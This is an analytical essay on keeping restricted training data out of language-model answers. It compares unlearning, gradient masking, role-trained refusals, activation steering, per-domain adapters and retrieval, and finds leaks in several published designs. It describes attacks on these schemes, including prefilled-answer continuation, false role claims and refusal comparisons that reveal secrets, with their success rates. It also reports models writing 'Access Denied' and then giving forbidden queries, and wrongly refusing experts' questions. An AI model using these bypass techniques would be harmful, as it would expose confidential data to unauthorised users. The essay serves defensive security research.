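In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removal, which eliminates the influence of training data on the weights, from suppression, which stops a model from producing certain outputs. They argue that policymakers often expect one to achieve the other. For example, a model may still be able to draw something like Spiderman even if every copyrighted picture of him is removed from its training data, and filtering a model's outputs doesn't remove the data's influence on its weights.

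Removal is better suited to enforcing security labels than to many of the policy aims Bogen and colleagues discuss, because a label applies to specific files that an organisation can list. Noninterference also permits outputs that resemble a secret if the model could have produced them from public data. If Charlie can infer the planned layoffs from public files, unlearning the personnel files can't keep the layoffs from him, even if an official wants them hidden in any form.

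The company could safely relabel its weights as public after exact unlearning if it found every restricted file and every derived copy. It would also need training records to prove the deletion, since no one can confirm it from the finished weights alone. Exact unlearning is usually affordable for a model fine-tuned from a public base, because the company can return to the base model and fine-tune it again on only the public files. Microsoft in effect tells Copilot Tuning customers to do this after a valid deletion request. If the restricted files were part of pretraining, exact unlearning could require repeating most of the original training run.

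Certified removal could justify a lower label for a linear component if an official accepted the leakage allowed by its $\varepsilon$ as a declassification. Gradient ascent and RMU couldn't justify a lower label for weights that Charlie can download, fine-tune or compress. They are also too weak for a chat service, because Zhang and colleagues used ordinary questions and still found about a fifth of the knowledge that was meant to be forgotten.

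Distillation into a new network is the hardest case. The experiments are encouraging, but they used models of at most a few billion parameters and mainly measured how quickly knowledge returned. Under the high-water-mark rule, the student keeps the teacher's label. An official could declassify the student, but that decision would rest on known recovery methods having failed. A single identifier or yes-or-no fact might still survive without affecting the scores.

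## Can one network be trained to keep restricted knowledge apart?

Unlearning is meant to separate data after training has mixed it. The company could instead try to keep the data separate from the start, by training one network on all its files and controlling which files update which weights. Or it could leave the knowledge mixed and train the network to adjust its answers to who is asking. Either way, the company runs one shared network, which is cheaper than running a separate model for every access policy.

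### Sending restricted files to their own weights

Each layer of a language model contains many small computing units, called neurons, each with its own weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) add extra neurons to certain layers and set them aside for restricted data. The whole network processes every document during training, but when a document is restricted, a mask on the gradients blocks or shrinks the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so most of the learning goes into the extra ones. After training, they delete the extra neurons and briefly fine-tune the rest of the network on permitted data to repair the damage from the deletion.

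Cloud and colleagues tested routing on a small model trained on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as restricted. Filtering the restricted stories out of training was more robust than routing when all of them were labelled, but routing removed more than filtering did when some labels were missing. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Once the extra neurons predict forest stories well, an unlabelled forest story produces only a small error, so the other neurons learn little from it. Routing also made the model perform worse on permitted stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

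In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method into selective gradient masking, which reserves a few weights in every layer and handles three kinds of data differently.

| Training data | During processing | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Marked restricted | Whole network active | Reserved weights only |
| Marked permitted | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
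| Unmarked | Whole network active | All weights |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They can also keep a copy with those weights intact, so one training run yields a model for Bob and a model for Charlie.

To measure what remains, they trained models on English and Spanish stories and treated the Spanish as restricted. When they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unmarked, the model after deletion predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leakage of 0.7% of the unmarked text. With up to 40% unmarked, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% in the largest model they tested this way, which had only 64 million parameters. Smaller models leaked more. These figures are encouraging for removing a broad skill, but they don't rule out leaks of individual facts, since 965,000 tokens is roughly 700,000 words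 and one sentence is enough to reveal a salary.

They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The resulting model knew less biology than one trained without the biology articles, because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology. Restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of further training on biology, compared with 50 after RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. Masking needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

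### Why deleting the reserved weights isn't enough

Suppose the toy model has two weights, $a$ for general use and $b$ for personnel data, and its prediction is their sum. The loss on a record $x$ is $(a+b-x)^2$, both weights start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The first step uses the personnel record, 10, and masks the gradient of $a$, so only $b$ changes, from 0 to 2. The next step trains $a$ on the public record, 2. The prediction is already 2, so the gradient is zero and $a$ stays at 0. The company then deletes $b$.

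Without the personnel record, $a$ would have moved to 0.4. In general, a personnel record $h$ leaves

$$a = 0.4 - 0.04h$$

so if Charlie knows the public record and the training settings, he can compute $h$ from $a$ exactly. The mask blocked every direct update from the personnel record to $a$, but $b$ affected the prediction on the public record, and that prediction determined how $a$ changed. Following the labels through training gives the same result, because the public step reads $b$, which has the label {personnel}.

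*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) proves a similar result for a simple two-layer network. Even if masking confines an example to one neuron, deleting that neuron doesn't recover the model that never saw the example, and the gap grows with training. Cloud and colleagues found the same dependence in a 700-million-parameter model after routing 20 virology-related words to reserved neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on ordinary web text by 1.9, more than the 1.7 increase on text about biological threats, so the rest of the network had come to rely on them. Brief further training reversed most of the increase on ordinary text.

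Selective gradient masking has a partial remedy, which is to switch off the reserved weights while training on data marked permitted. In the toy model, $b$ is then zero during the public step, and $a$ moves to 0.4 whatever the personnel record was. If the company trained on all its public files this way, the remaining weights would match the counterfactual model's, provided that no information crossed by other routes, such as shared word representations or the running averages that many training programs keep. The company would in effect have a public model with a detachable module, much like a separate adapter for each domain.

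But Shilov and colleagues treated only 10% of the non-biology text this way. They left the other 90% unmarked because absorption works only if the reserved weights are active when the model trains on a mislabelled document. A developer therefore has to choose between switching the reserved weights off for all public files, which gives exact separation if the labels are right, and leaving them on, which gives approximate separation that tolerates wrong labels.

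### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues found that strict masking also made models worse at general prediction, because most neurons no longer learned from the masked text. Their alternative lets every document train a shared set of neurons, 70% of the total in their small-scale tests. The other 30% form a pool of "sinks". Each document has an identifier that always activates the same part of the pool, so details specific to that document can build up there when it recurs. Training on other documents tends to overwrite such details in the shared neurons. After training, the developer switches off the whole pool.

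In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated training documents and unseen ones, so up to half of the memorization may have remained. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but much less well when 50% did.

Sinks are meant to remove the documents' wording but keep any general knowledge in them. So if the company used sinks for its personnel files, the shared neurons could still learn the pay scale.

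### Shrinking the computation a request can reach

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, start from a model that has already been trained. Computer security has a principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs for its task. They apply this to the model's internal computation. They replace a weight matrix $W$ with a sum of simple components and let each request use only the first $g$ of them:

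$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_i A_i$$

Here $B_i$ is a column, $A_i$ is a row, and $g$ is the privilege level, which can depend on the user and the question. The researchers fine-tune the components so that the model still works at low levels. In a test on matching brackets, lowering $g$ reduced accuracy on hard problems first. Lowering $g$ only in selected layers of a half-billion-parameter model reduced scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while largely preserving scores in other subjects.

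This limits capability for one request and doesn't remove the influence of any training data. Suppose training on public files alone would have given a matrix two components with strengths 2 and 1, and the personnel files raised the first to 3. Switching off the second component for Charlie leaves the first at 3, which still reflects the personnel files. The full weights also stay on the server for the next user. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that prompting or further fine-tuning may recover suppressed capabilities, and that the method is not a safety guarantee on its own.

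### Training a model to respect roles

A simpler plan is to leave the knowledge where it is and teach the model when to refuse. In *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an authorised user supplies a secret key that unlocks restricted knowledge in the weights. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) hides the authorisation signal in the wording of the question. A small language model rewrites every question before the main model receives it. The small model can freely use the 500 most common words. The rest of its vocabulary is split at random into two halves, and it strongly favours one half for experts and the other for laypeople. The researchers then fine-tune the main model to answer questions worded for experts and refuse restricted questions worded for laypeople. A layperson can't fake the signal by copying an expert's phrasing, because the small model rewrites whatever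 they type.

Saha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on medical and legal questions, plus trivia that anyone could ask. On six medical and legal test sets, GPT-4o refused at least 99.8% of laypeople's questions. GPT-4.1-mini refused all of their questions from the sources it had trained on, but answered 36% and 43% of them in two unfamiliar medical sets. GPT-4o also wrongly refused 15% of experts' questions in one legal set.

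The researchers attacked each model by presenting the opening words of a real answer as the model's own interrupted reply and asking it to continue. This worked about 0.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 23% to 44% on GPT-4.1-mini. The same attack in the experts' wording succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4o, which shows that the model still contained the knowledge and that its response depended on the signal.

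Real permissions are usually more complicated than a split between experts and laypeople. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) gave each database in two large collections, Spider and BIRD, four roles with access to different tables and columns. The model receives the role's permissions and a question in its prompt, and must either write a database query or refuse. The table shows how often three systems allowed a forbidden query on BIRD.

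| Average length of the policy | GPT-4o-mini with examples | GPT-4o-mini with a second model call as checker | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 characters | 12.8% | 5.5% | 8% |
| 8,000 characters | 22.8% | 17.3% | 20% |
| 22,700 characters | 19.2% | 33.0% | 40% |

These were ordinary questions, not attempts to trick the model. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then gave the forbidden query anyway. Klisura and colleagues graded the models with a conventional program that compares each query with the permissions, and a real database could run the same kind of check before returning any data. That check wouldn't work on an answer that comes from the model's weights, because the answer has no list of tables and columns to compare with the permissions.

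### Steering the activations

The two most recent methods leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust its activations during each answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, observed that the same question produces distinguishable activations under different permissions. For each permission they average the activations over sample questions, which gives a reference point called an anchor. When a user asks something, the system measures how far the activations $h$ are from that user's anchor $c_p$. If they are close, it does nothing, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, it moves them:

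$$h' = h + \alpha(c_p - h) - \beta \sum_j (c_j - h)$$

The sum is over the anchors of permissions the user lacks. With the chosen settings, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.02$, the activations move more than halfway to the permitted anchor and slightly away from the others.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns the adjustment instead. In one model, 13 of 3,584 directions captured 80% of the change that permissions caused in activations. PERMIT therefore changes activations only within a small set of learned directions, using a separate small transformation for each permission. This adds less than 0.002% to the parameter count.

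Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 11,000 invented questions about a company with five departments. Sun and colleagues used medical records, with four roles, each with four permission levels. Both groups compared their method with a prompt that stated the rules. The attacks in the last two columns included false claims to a higher role.

| Method | Ordinary leaks, rules in prompt | Ordinary leaks, steering | Successful attacks, rules in prompt | Successful attacks, steering |
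|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three models | 1.8–3.3% | 0.5–0.9% | 28–31% | 8–10% |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.2% | 2.5% | not reported | not reported |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues calculate ordinary violations from how often restricted terms appear, which can miss paraphrases, while Sun and colleagues count answers that disclose restricted information.

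The experiments also provide little evidence about restricted training data. Sun and colleagues put the medical records in the prompt, where a system could often protect a restricted field by leaving it out of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used existing models that had not trained on data about the company they invented. Klisura and colleagues kept the data in databases. The sudoLLM experiments do concern knowledge in the weights, but only general medical and legal knowledge that anyone may look up. None of the four tested a model that had trained on one department's confidential files and then had to keep them from another department.

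### Why a low violation rate is not noninterference

Suppose the company's role-trained assistant never gives Charlie a forbidden fact. He asks whether the company plans to dismiss Alice, and the assistant replies that he lacks permission to see that information. He asks the same about Bob, and it replies that it has no information. Charlie has learned something about Alice by comparing the two replies, even though a tester would count the refusal as a success.

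The refusals don't need to be perfectly consistent for this to work. Suppose the assistant refuses 95% of the time when a dismissal letter exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't, and Charlie initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a letter. After one refusal, the chance is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 35\%$$

The measured violation rate is still zero, but noninterference requires the answers that the counterfactual model would give, and that model couldn't treat the two questions differently because of a letter it had never seen. A refusal is harmless if it follows from a rule that doesn't depend on the files, such as declining every question about dismissals. That can't be assumed of a model trained on the letters, because they helped set the weights that produce the refusal.

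A violation rate is also an average over a tester's questions, while an attacker can choose questions and repeat them. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. If the chance is 0.5%, an attacker needs about 140 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. And if Charlie obtains the weights, he can run the model without the rewriting or steering. Saha and colleagues state that their scheme adds no security if an adversary can directly access the provider's main model.

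### Where mistakes are tolerable

Supporters of these methods mostly don't claim formal guarantees. Saha and colleagues present sudoLLM as an extra layer on top of existing safeguards, and Sun and colleagues explicitly say their method offers no formal guarantees. Supporters argue instead that the methods are practical. Fine-tuning for sudoLLM took 12,000 examples, and steering needs no change to the main model's weights. Steering can also give a partial answer where a strict system would refuse, such as describing a patient's treatment but leaving out the address. If Bob changes jobs, the company can change his role immediately without retraining the model.

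This argument is good when a leak would only be a nuisance and most users are honest. Saha and colleagues suggest parental controls as an application, and a company might reasonably use role training to keep draft announcements out of casual answers to staff. The argument is much weaker for salaries or classified reports, where one determined user can cause the damage and the company can't withdraw the answer.

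Even in a strict system, masking could also reduce the harm from wrong labels. For example, a salary memo saved in the public folder by mistake would still pass the access check. If the company reserved weights for personnel data and deleted them from Charlie's copy, the deletion might also remove much of what the model learned from the memo, because of absorption. This would not justify a lower label for a model trained on personnel files.

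## Which designs keep restricted data out of an answer completely?

Role training and activation steering try to control what a model reveals after it has learned from restricted files. A system can instead first select the files a user may draw on, then compute the answer from those files alone. If Charlie's answer comes only from the public files, nothing in the personnel files can change it.

Such a system meets the test of Wutschitz and colleagues, $f(x, D, U) = f(x, D_U, U)$, where $D_U$ is the data that all the users in $U$ may read. The guarantee doesn't depend on understanding what happens inside the model. It also covers long conversations, because if every answer comes only from permitted data, so does the whole transcript.

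The condition applies to everything that affects the answer, including the weights, the program that chooses which weights to use, the rule for combining them, and any settings a developer tuned beforehand. Several published designs separate the weights carefully but let restricted data affect the answer through one of the other parts.

### A model for each access set

The simplest design is to train a separate model on each set of files that a user is allowed to read. The company would train one model each for Alice, Bob and Charlie. When Alice and Bob write a document together, they would use Charlie's model, which is trained only on public files. Each user can hold the weights of their own model.

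In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call separately trained models a gold standard, but consider it prohibitively expensive to train and run many of them at the scale of today's largest systems. Wutschitz and colleagues raise the same objection for organisations with many users.

Ten restricted domains give 1,024 possible access sets, and each domain belongs to 512 of them. Training a model for each set would therefore take 5,120 passes, each over one restricted domain, compared with ten if the company trained on each domain once. An eleventh domain would double the number of models.

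Real organisations need far fewer. If nobody may read more than two restricted domains, there are $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$ access sets, and a limit of three gives 176. The company can also skip any set that no user or group has. But when someone's duties change, they may need a combination of domains that no existing model covers.

### An adapter for each domain

The company can instead train one adapter per domain and combine the permitted ones when a question arrives. Ten domains then need ten adapters, however many access sets there are. The hard part is then choosing and combining the adapters without using forbidden data.

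Tiwari and colleagues developed such a system. They started from a public language model and trained a separate "expert" on each domain, so each expert depends only on the public model and its own domain's data. They compared five kinds of expert, including fully fine-tuned copies of the model. They used adapters for the main experiments because adapters had the fewest trained weights and were nearly as accurate as full copies.

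When a user submits text, a program called a gate chooses the $k$ most relevant experts that the user may use, with $k = 3$ by default. The simplest gate requires the user to name the text's domain. Before deployment, the developers measure every expert's perplexity on held-out text from every domain and store the results in a table. The gate looks up the row for the named domain, removes the forbidden experts and takes the $k$ remaining experts with the lowest perplexity. If the user names a forbidden domain, the system returns an error. Every table entry the gate uses depends on one permitted domain's text and one permitted expert, so this gate passes the test.

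The pairwise gate works when the user doesn't name a domain. It uses BERT, a public model that turns text into a list of 768 numbers (a vector), and compares the vector for the user's text with a stored vector for each permitted domain. It then favours domains with more training data, because their experts tend to be better. If $\varphi_n$ is the similarity to domain $n$, the adjusted score is

$$\varphi'_n = \varphi_n + \lambda S_n$$

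where $S_n$ is domain $n$'s share of the training samples in the permitted domains, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. If the gate calculated the share from all domains, permitted or not, the number of personnel files could affect which experts it chose for Charlie.

The system then combines the chosen experts' predictions for the next token. Each expert's weight depends on how well it predicted the text so far:

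$$w_j = \frac{P_j(\text{text so far})}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_i(\text{text so far})}$$

If the text was three times as likely under one of two experts as under the other, their weights are 75% and 25%. This rule needs no extra training and uses only the permitted experts. Averaging the experts' parameters into a single expert takes less compute, because only that one expert has to run.

### Results on Reddit and code

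Tiwari and colleagues tested the system on two collections of public text, with invented access rules. They used GPT-2 with a year of comments from 50 Reddit forums, treating each forum as a domain. They used OPT, a language model from Meta, with 79 code repositories in five programming languages. They tried 500 of the possible access policies for Reddit and 790 for code.

The table shows how much lower perplexity was than the public model's when the user had access to every domain. The joint model, fine-tuned on all the data together, is the insecure baseline.

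| Data | Separate experts | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Reddit forums | 38% | 48% |
| 79 code repositories | 44–62%, depending on the language | about 75% |

The percentages make the gap on code look smaller than it is. The joint model's 75% reduction leaves a quarter of the public model's perplexity, while the separate experts' reductions of 44% to 62% leave 38% to 56%. The separate experts' perplexity on code was therefore 1.5 to 2.2 times the joint model's, compared with only about 1.2 times on Reddit.

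Users with fewer permissions benefited less. With one permitted forum, perplexity fell by only 11.5% on average, because a randomly chosen forum often had little to do with the test text. When Tiwari and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of 50 access policies, accuracy also fell as the number of permitted domains shrank, so most of this effect comes from having less relevant data.

Related domains could partly make up for a missing one. When a user could access many domains but not the one the test text came from, the largest improvement was only 8% smaller on Reddit and 4% smaller on Python code. The system can predict a forbidden forum's text well without leaking it, because it would make the same predictions if that forum had never existed.

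The system slowed generation by at most 1.9% in the test. That was with 10,000 domains and three experts running at once on separate processors, when it generated 500 tokens in 10.6 seconds, compared with 10.4 for the ordinary model. However, running three experts takes about three times the computation. Averaging the experts' weights avoids that, but on Reddit it reduced the improvement from 38% to 29%.

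The accuracy and speed figures come from different settings. In the accuracy tests, the gates that had to infer the domain received 10,000 tokens by default, while the gate in the speed test received 100. Many Reddit forums could be identified from 128 tokens, but a few needed as many as 8,000. A question to the company's assistant might have only 20, so the gate would sometimes choose less useful experts, which would make the answers worse but not less secure.

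### A leak in the cluster gate

The third gate is meant for systems with very many domains. Before deployment, it groups all the domains into clusters by the similarity of their vectors. For each question, it finds the cluster with the closest centre and considers only the permitted experts in that cluster. Tiwari and colleagues recognised that forbidden domains could affect this choice, so the gate recalculates each centre from the permitted domains alone. But it keeps the original cluster assignments, which depend on every domain, including the forbidden ones.

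To see the consequence in a simplified case, suppose each domain's vector is a single number. Charlie may use three domains, at 0, 5 and 10, and a fourth is hidden from him. The system divides all four into two clusters to minimize the sum of squared distances between the domains and their cluster averages. Charlie's question is at 5, and the gate selects two experts.

| Hidden domain | Clusters | Centres recalculated from permitted domains | Experts chosen |
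|---|---|---|---|
| at 1 | {0, 1} and {5, 10} | 0 and 7.5 | 5 and 10 |
| at 9 | {0, 5} and {9, 10} | 2.5 and 10 | 0 and 5 |

In both rows, the squared distances for the best grouping add up to 13, and the next best grouping gives 14. The centre nearest to Charlie's question is 7.5 when the hidden domain is at 1, and 2.5 when it is at 9. Charlie's question and all the data he may use are the same both times, but different experts answer him, so the answer can change. The algorithm as published therefore doesn't satisfy the paper's own definition of noninterference.

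The real system compares vectors of 768 numbers by the angle between them, and the paper doesn't name its clustering method. The same problem can arise with any method that lets forbidden domains affect how it groups the permitted ones. The leak violates strict noninterference, even though it is probably small. It reveals at most something about the subject of the hidden files, and often the forbidden domains wouldn't change the grouping.

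The developers could easily fix the clustering by forming clusters separately for each access policy, or by setting the centres in advance from public text and assigning each domain to the nearest one. With preset centres, a domain's cluster would depend only on its own files. Most organisations could instead use the pairwise gate, which was also more accurate. It took about 0.16 seconds to search 10,000 domains and became slow only with hundreds of thousands.

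Settings can leak restricted data in a similar way. Tiwari and colleagues studied the best number of experts, $k$, using validation text from all 50 Reddit forums. If the company chose $k$ this way, the personnel files could affect how many experts answer Charlie. A choice among five values reveals at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, but those bits can still come from restricted data. The company can prevent this by choosing settings on public text, or by choosing them separately for each access set using only the data in that set.

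### Retrieval into a public model

Another way to keep restricted data out of the weights is not to train on it. In retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. If the model is trained only on public data and the search covers only documents the user may read, then

$$f(x, D, U) = g_\theta(x, D_U)$$

where $\theta$, the model's weights, is public. The weights are the same for everyone and can be published.

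The system has to apply permissions before it ranks the documents. Suppose it picks the ten best matches from all the company's documents and then deletes those Charlie isn't allowed to read. He would get fewer documents whenever personnel files were among the ten, so his answer would depend on files he can't see.

Wutschitz and colleagues compared retrieval with fine-tuning on two collections of scientific articles, one from the publisher Elsevier and one from arXiv, a site for research papers. They treated authors as users with access to their own articles. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the start of an abstract and had it predict the rest. The table shows perplexity when the model was given the first quarter of the abstract.

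| Method | Elsevier | arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| Joint model fine-tuned on all articles | 10.3 | 13.5 |
| Retrieval from the same authors' other articles | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Retrieval from the article itself | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Retrieval from a random author's articles | 10.7 | 12.6 |

Retrieval from other articles by the same authors, the most realistic test of writing something new, beat both the public model and the joint model. Irrelevant passages from a random author made predictions slightly worse than no passages.

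They also compared retrieval with fine-tuning a separate model for each access set, using 50 abstracts from each collection. The fine-tuned models had perplexities of 8.4 on Elsevier and 10.3 on arXiv, while retrieval from the same documents gave 7.8 and 8.0. In this comparison, both methods could use the body of the article whose abstract they were predicting.

These results are good evidence that retrieval can give useful answers under strict noninterference, but weaker evidence that it is better than training. The joint model did worse than the public model on arXiv, so its fine-tuning evidently went badly, even though the researchers tried several settings. The task also suits retrieval, since an abstract often repeats phrases from the article.

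Tiwari and colleagues argue that organisations will need both retrieval and training. Retrieval works well when a few passages contain the answer. Training may be better for learning a writing style, specialised vocabulary or patterns spread over thousands of documents, too many to fit in a prompt. Some systems, such as image classifiers, have no obvious way to use retrieved documents. Long prompts also make each answer more expensive.

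However, retrieval handles changes in permissions much better. If Bob loses access to a file, the next search can leave it out, whereas an adapter trained on that file needs retraining.

*SILO Language Models* (2023) uses a related method to reduce legal risk. Its model is trained only on permissively licensed text and consults a separate store of riskier text while answering. In one version, the store directly adjusts next-token probabilities. This greatly narrowed the performance gap with a model trained without such limits, and sometimes closed it. SILO was designed for copyright and gives everyone the same store, but a company could give each user a store containing only documents that user is permitted to see.

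### Combining several adapters

Jayaraman and colleagues tested three ways to serve a user with access to several domains, using models with seven and eight billion parameters. Activate trains an adapter for each domain and averages the permitted adapters' effects inside the model. It needs no extra training, but the adapters interfere with each other, and performance collapsed with more than two. Merge combines the trained adapters' weights in advance for each access set. It performed better than Activate with three or more adapters, but still got worse as the number grew. Union trains a new adapter on the combined data of each access set. It performed best, but again requires up to $2^n$ training runs for $n$ domains.

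The difference was large even with two domains. On SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions that was split into ten subjects for the test, the right pair of domains improved the eight-billion-parameter model's exact-match accuracy over a wrong pair by 59 percentage points with Union, 20 with Activate and 18 with Merge.

All three methods can satisfy noninterference, provided that the developers also choose the training settings without using forbidden data. Union needs particular care because the paper calls a response "relevant" if it uses weights that the user's domains helped to train. Under a literal reading, an adapter trained on both engineering and personnel files would qualify for Alice, because the engineering files helped to train it. The proof instead assigns her an adapter that no other domain has affected, and this rule keeps the personnel files out of her answers.

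*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) also trains an adapter for each access group, but its method of choosing adapters has a leak like the cluster gate's. The system turns sample text from every group into vectors, finds the directions that best separate the groups, and fits a statistical model of where each group lies along those directions. It excludes the adapters a user may not use only after these steps. A personnel collection can therefore change the directions and, as a result, the ranking of the public and engineering adapters.

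In a test on text from 21 websites, perplexity was between 1.9 and 4.2 when the user could use the site's adapter and between 15.2 and 68.0 when they couldn't. Removing the adapter therefore removed most of the benefit of training on the site's text, but the test didn't measure whether the forbidden site affected the choice among the other sites. The selection model takes little compute to fit, so the developers could fit one for each access set.

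*AC-LoRA* describes a simpler selection rule with no trained router. The system stores each dataset's document vectors with its adapter, retrieves adapters according to the user's permissions and each adapter's similarity to the question, and uses the same similarity scores to merge the responses. If the system calculates each score from the question and one permitted dataset, and rescales the scores using only permitted datasets, restricted data can't affect the result.

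*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) gives each access policy its own adapter and uses a secret token to unlock sensitive knowledge. This doesn't guarantee noninterference if an adapter that a user can access has learned from data forbidden to that user. For example, one policy might reveal full records while another masks personal details. If a company trains the second adapter on masked personnel files, whatever remains after masking can still affect its answers. Training on those files is acceptable only if the company has declassified the masked text for everyone who uses that adapter.

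### Experts inside one large model

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several small networks and a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers normally train the router and all the experts together, so every part depends on all the data. Removing the personnel expert from such a model would not remove the effect of the personnel files on the router or the other experts.

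*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets data owners train experts separately. Each owner takes a public model and adds a second expert to each layer. The owner freezes everything from the public model and trains only the new experts and the part of the router that directs tokens to them. Because every owner's experts learn to work alongside the same frozen model, they can also work with each other when combined. To exclude an owner's data, the operator removes that owner's experts and their part of the router.

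The full model combined a public model with experts from seven simulated private collections, including news, code and academic papers. It averaged 51.3 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. At this stage, each private component depends only on public data and its own collection, so removing the personnel experts would remove all influence of the personnel files.

The paper also describes an optional step that breaks this guarantee. The owner of each private collection trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble the private ones, and the operator then tunes the whole router on all the selected documents. Although these documents are public, their selection depends on the private data. If the classifier for the personnel files selected many articles about layoffs, tuning on those articles could change when the router uses the engineering experts. Removing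 the personnel experts afterwards would not undo the change.

The extra step raised the average score only from 51.3 to 52.4, so a company that wants strict separation would lose little by leaving it out. It could also tune a separate copy of the router for each access set, using only documents selected with permitted data.

Roland and colleagues train a shared core and a removable module for each restricted subject in a single run. In tests with up to five billion parameters, this took a fifth of the training computation needed for five separate models and gave similar results. But restricted data can still affect the core. In the experiments on realistic data, half of the batches from a restricted subject also updated the core. A fifth of the general batches ran with a restricted module switched on, which lets the module affect what the core learns, as happened in the two-weight toy model.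 If both fractions were zero, the core would learn only from general data, and the method would become another way to train an adapter for each domain. Roland and colleagues present the method as an approximation to separate models, and they aim to remove dangerous skills rather than every trace of particular files.

### What separate training loses

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed steering activations by permission, call strict partitioning of a model's weights impractical because restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from general ability. This is a good objection to partitioning a model that has already learned both. It applies less to adapters, because the company separates the files before training and doesn't have to decide which weights hold which knowledge. If the engineering and personnel files use the same company jargon, each adapter can learn it independently.

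The drawback is that each adapter has fewer examples to learn from. Suppose ten departments each have 100 reports that follow the same underlying pattern. A joint model can estimate the pattern from all 1,000 reports instead of 100. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so each adapter's error would be about 3.2 times as large as the joint model's.

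Jayaraman and colleagues found signs of this effect when they compared separate adapters for each domain with one adapter trained on everything. With only about 4,100 training questions across ten domains, the joint adapter answered 17% of new SimpleQA questions correctly, and the separate ones answered 2%. With about 45,600 news articles across four domains, the two methods were almost equal, at 17% and 18%. The researchers expect separate adapters to improve with more data.

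Separate training can also miss connections between domains. Suppose an engineering file says that a project needs someone with a certain safety certificate, and a personnel file lists who has one. A manager who is allowed to read both files wants to know who could join the project. One adapter has learned the requirement and the other the names, so averaging their predictions may not produce the answer. An adapter trained on both domains could learn the connection, and retrieval could put both files in the same prompt.

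The company can avoid this manager's loss because the access rules don't forbid combining the two domains. It could train a joint adapter for the combinations that many people use and rely on retrieval for the rare ones. In Alice's case, however, strict noninterference forbids any improvement in engineering answers that comes from training on personnel files, even if the shared pattern is harmless. The company could still extract the harmless part, such as a blank report template, have someone review it, and move it to the public domain before training.

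## What can leak even when the labels are enforced?

A company can leak a secret even if it computes every answer from permitted files alone. Noninterference protects records that carry a restrictive label, but a secret fact can still reach Charlie through files nobody thought to restrict, a mislabeled file, text written by another model, or a model trained before the current permissions took effect.

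### Working out a secret from permitted files

Suppose salaries appear only in the personnel files, but two project budgets are public. One project employs two senior engineers and one junior engineer for \$500,000 a year. The other employs one senior and three juniors for the same amount. If everyone at the same grade earns the same, the senior salary $s$ and the junior salary $j$ satisfy

$$2s + j = 500{,}000, \qquad s + 3j = 500{,}000$$

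The only solution is $s = 200{,}000$ and $j = 100{,}000$. A model trained only on public files could tell Charlie what a senior engineer earns, without any influence from the personnel files.

This doesn't break noninterference, because changing only the personnel files would leave the answer as it was. In the real company, though, budgets and salaries change together. Let $Z$ be the restricted fact, $L$ all the permitted data, including the public text the base model learned from, and $O$ everything Charlie sees. If $O$ depends on $Z$ only through $L$, a standard result called the data processing inequality gives

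$$I(Z; O) \le I(Z; L)$$

The assistant can reveal anything about the fact that follows from the permitted data, but no more. Charlie could have solved the equations himself, but only after finding the right two budgets among thousands of files.

Language models can combine training examples to infer facts that no single example gives. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five hidden cities with names like "City 50337", using about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. They added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so no single example gave the answer. The models still did consistently better than the baseline when asked which country City 50337 was in or what people ate there. In other tasks, models learned how biased a coin was from individual flips,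 and wrote out a function after seeing only individual input-output pairs.

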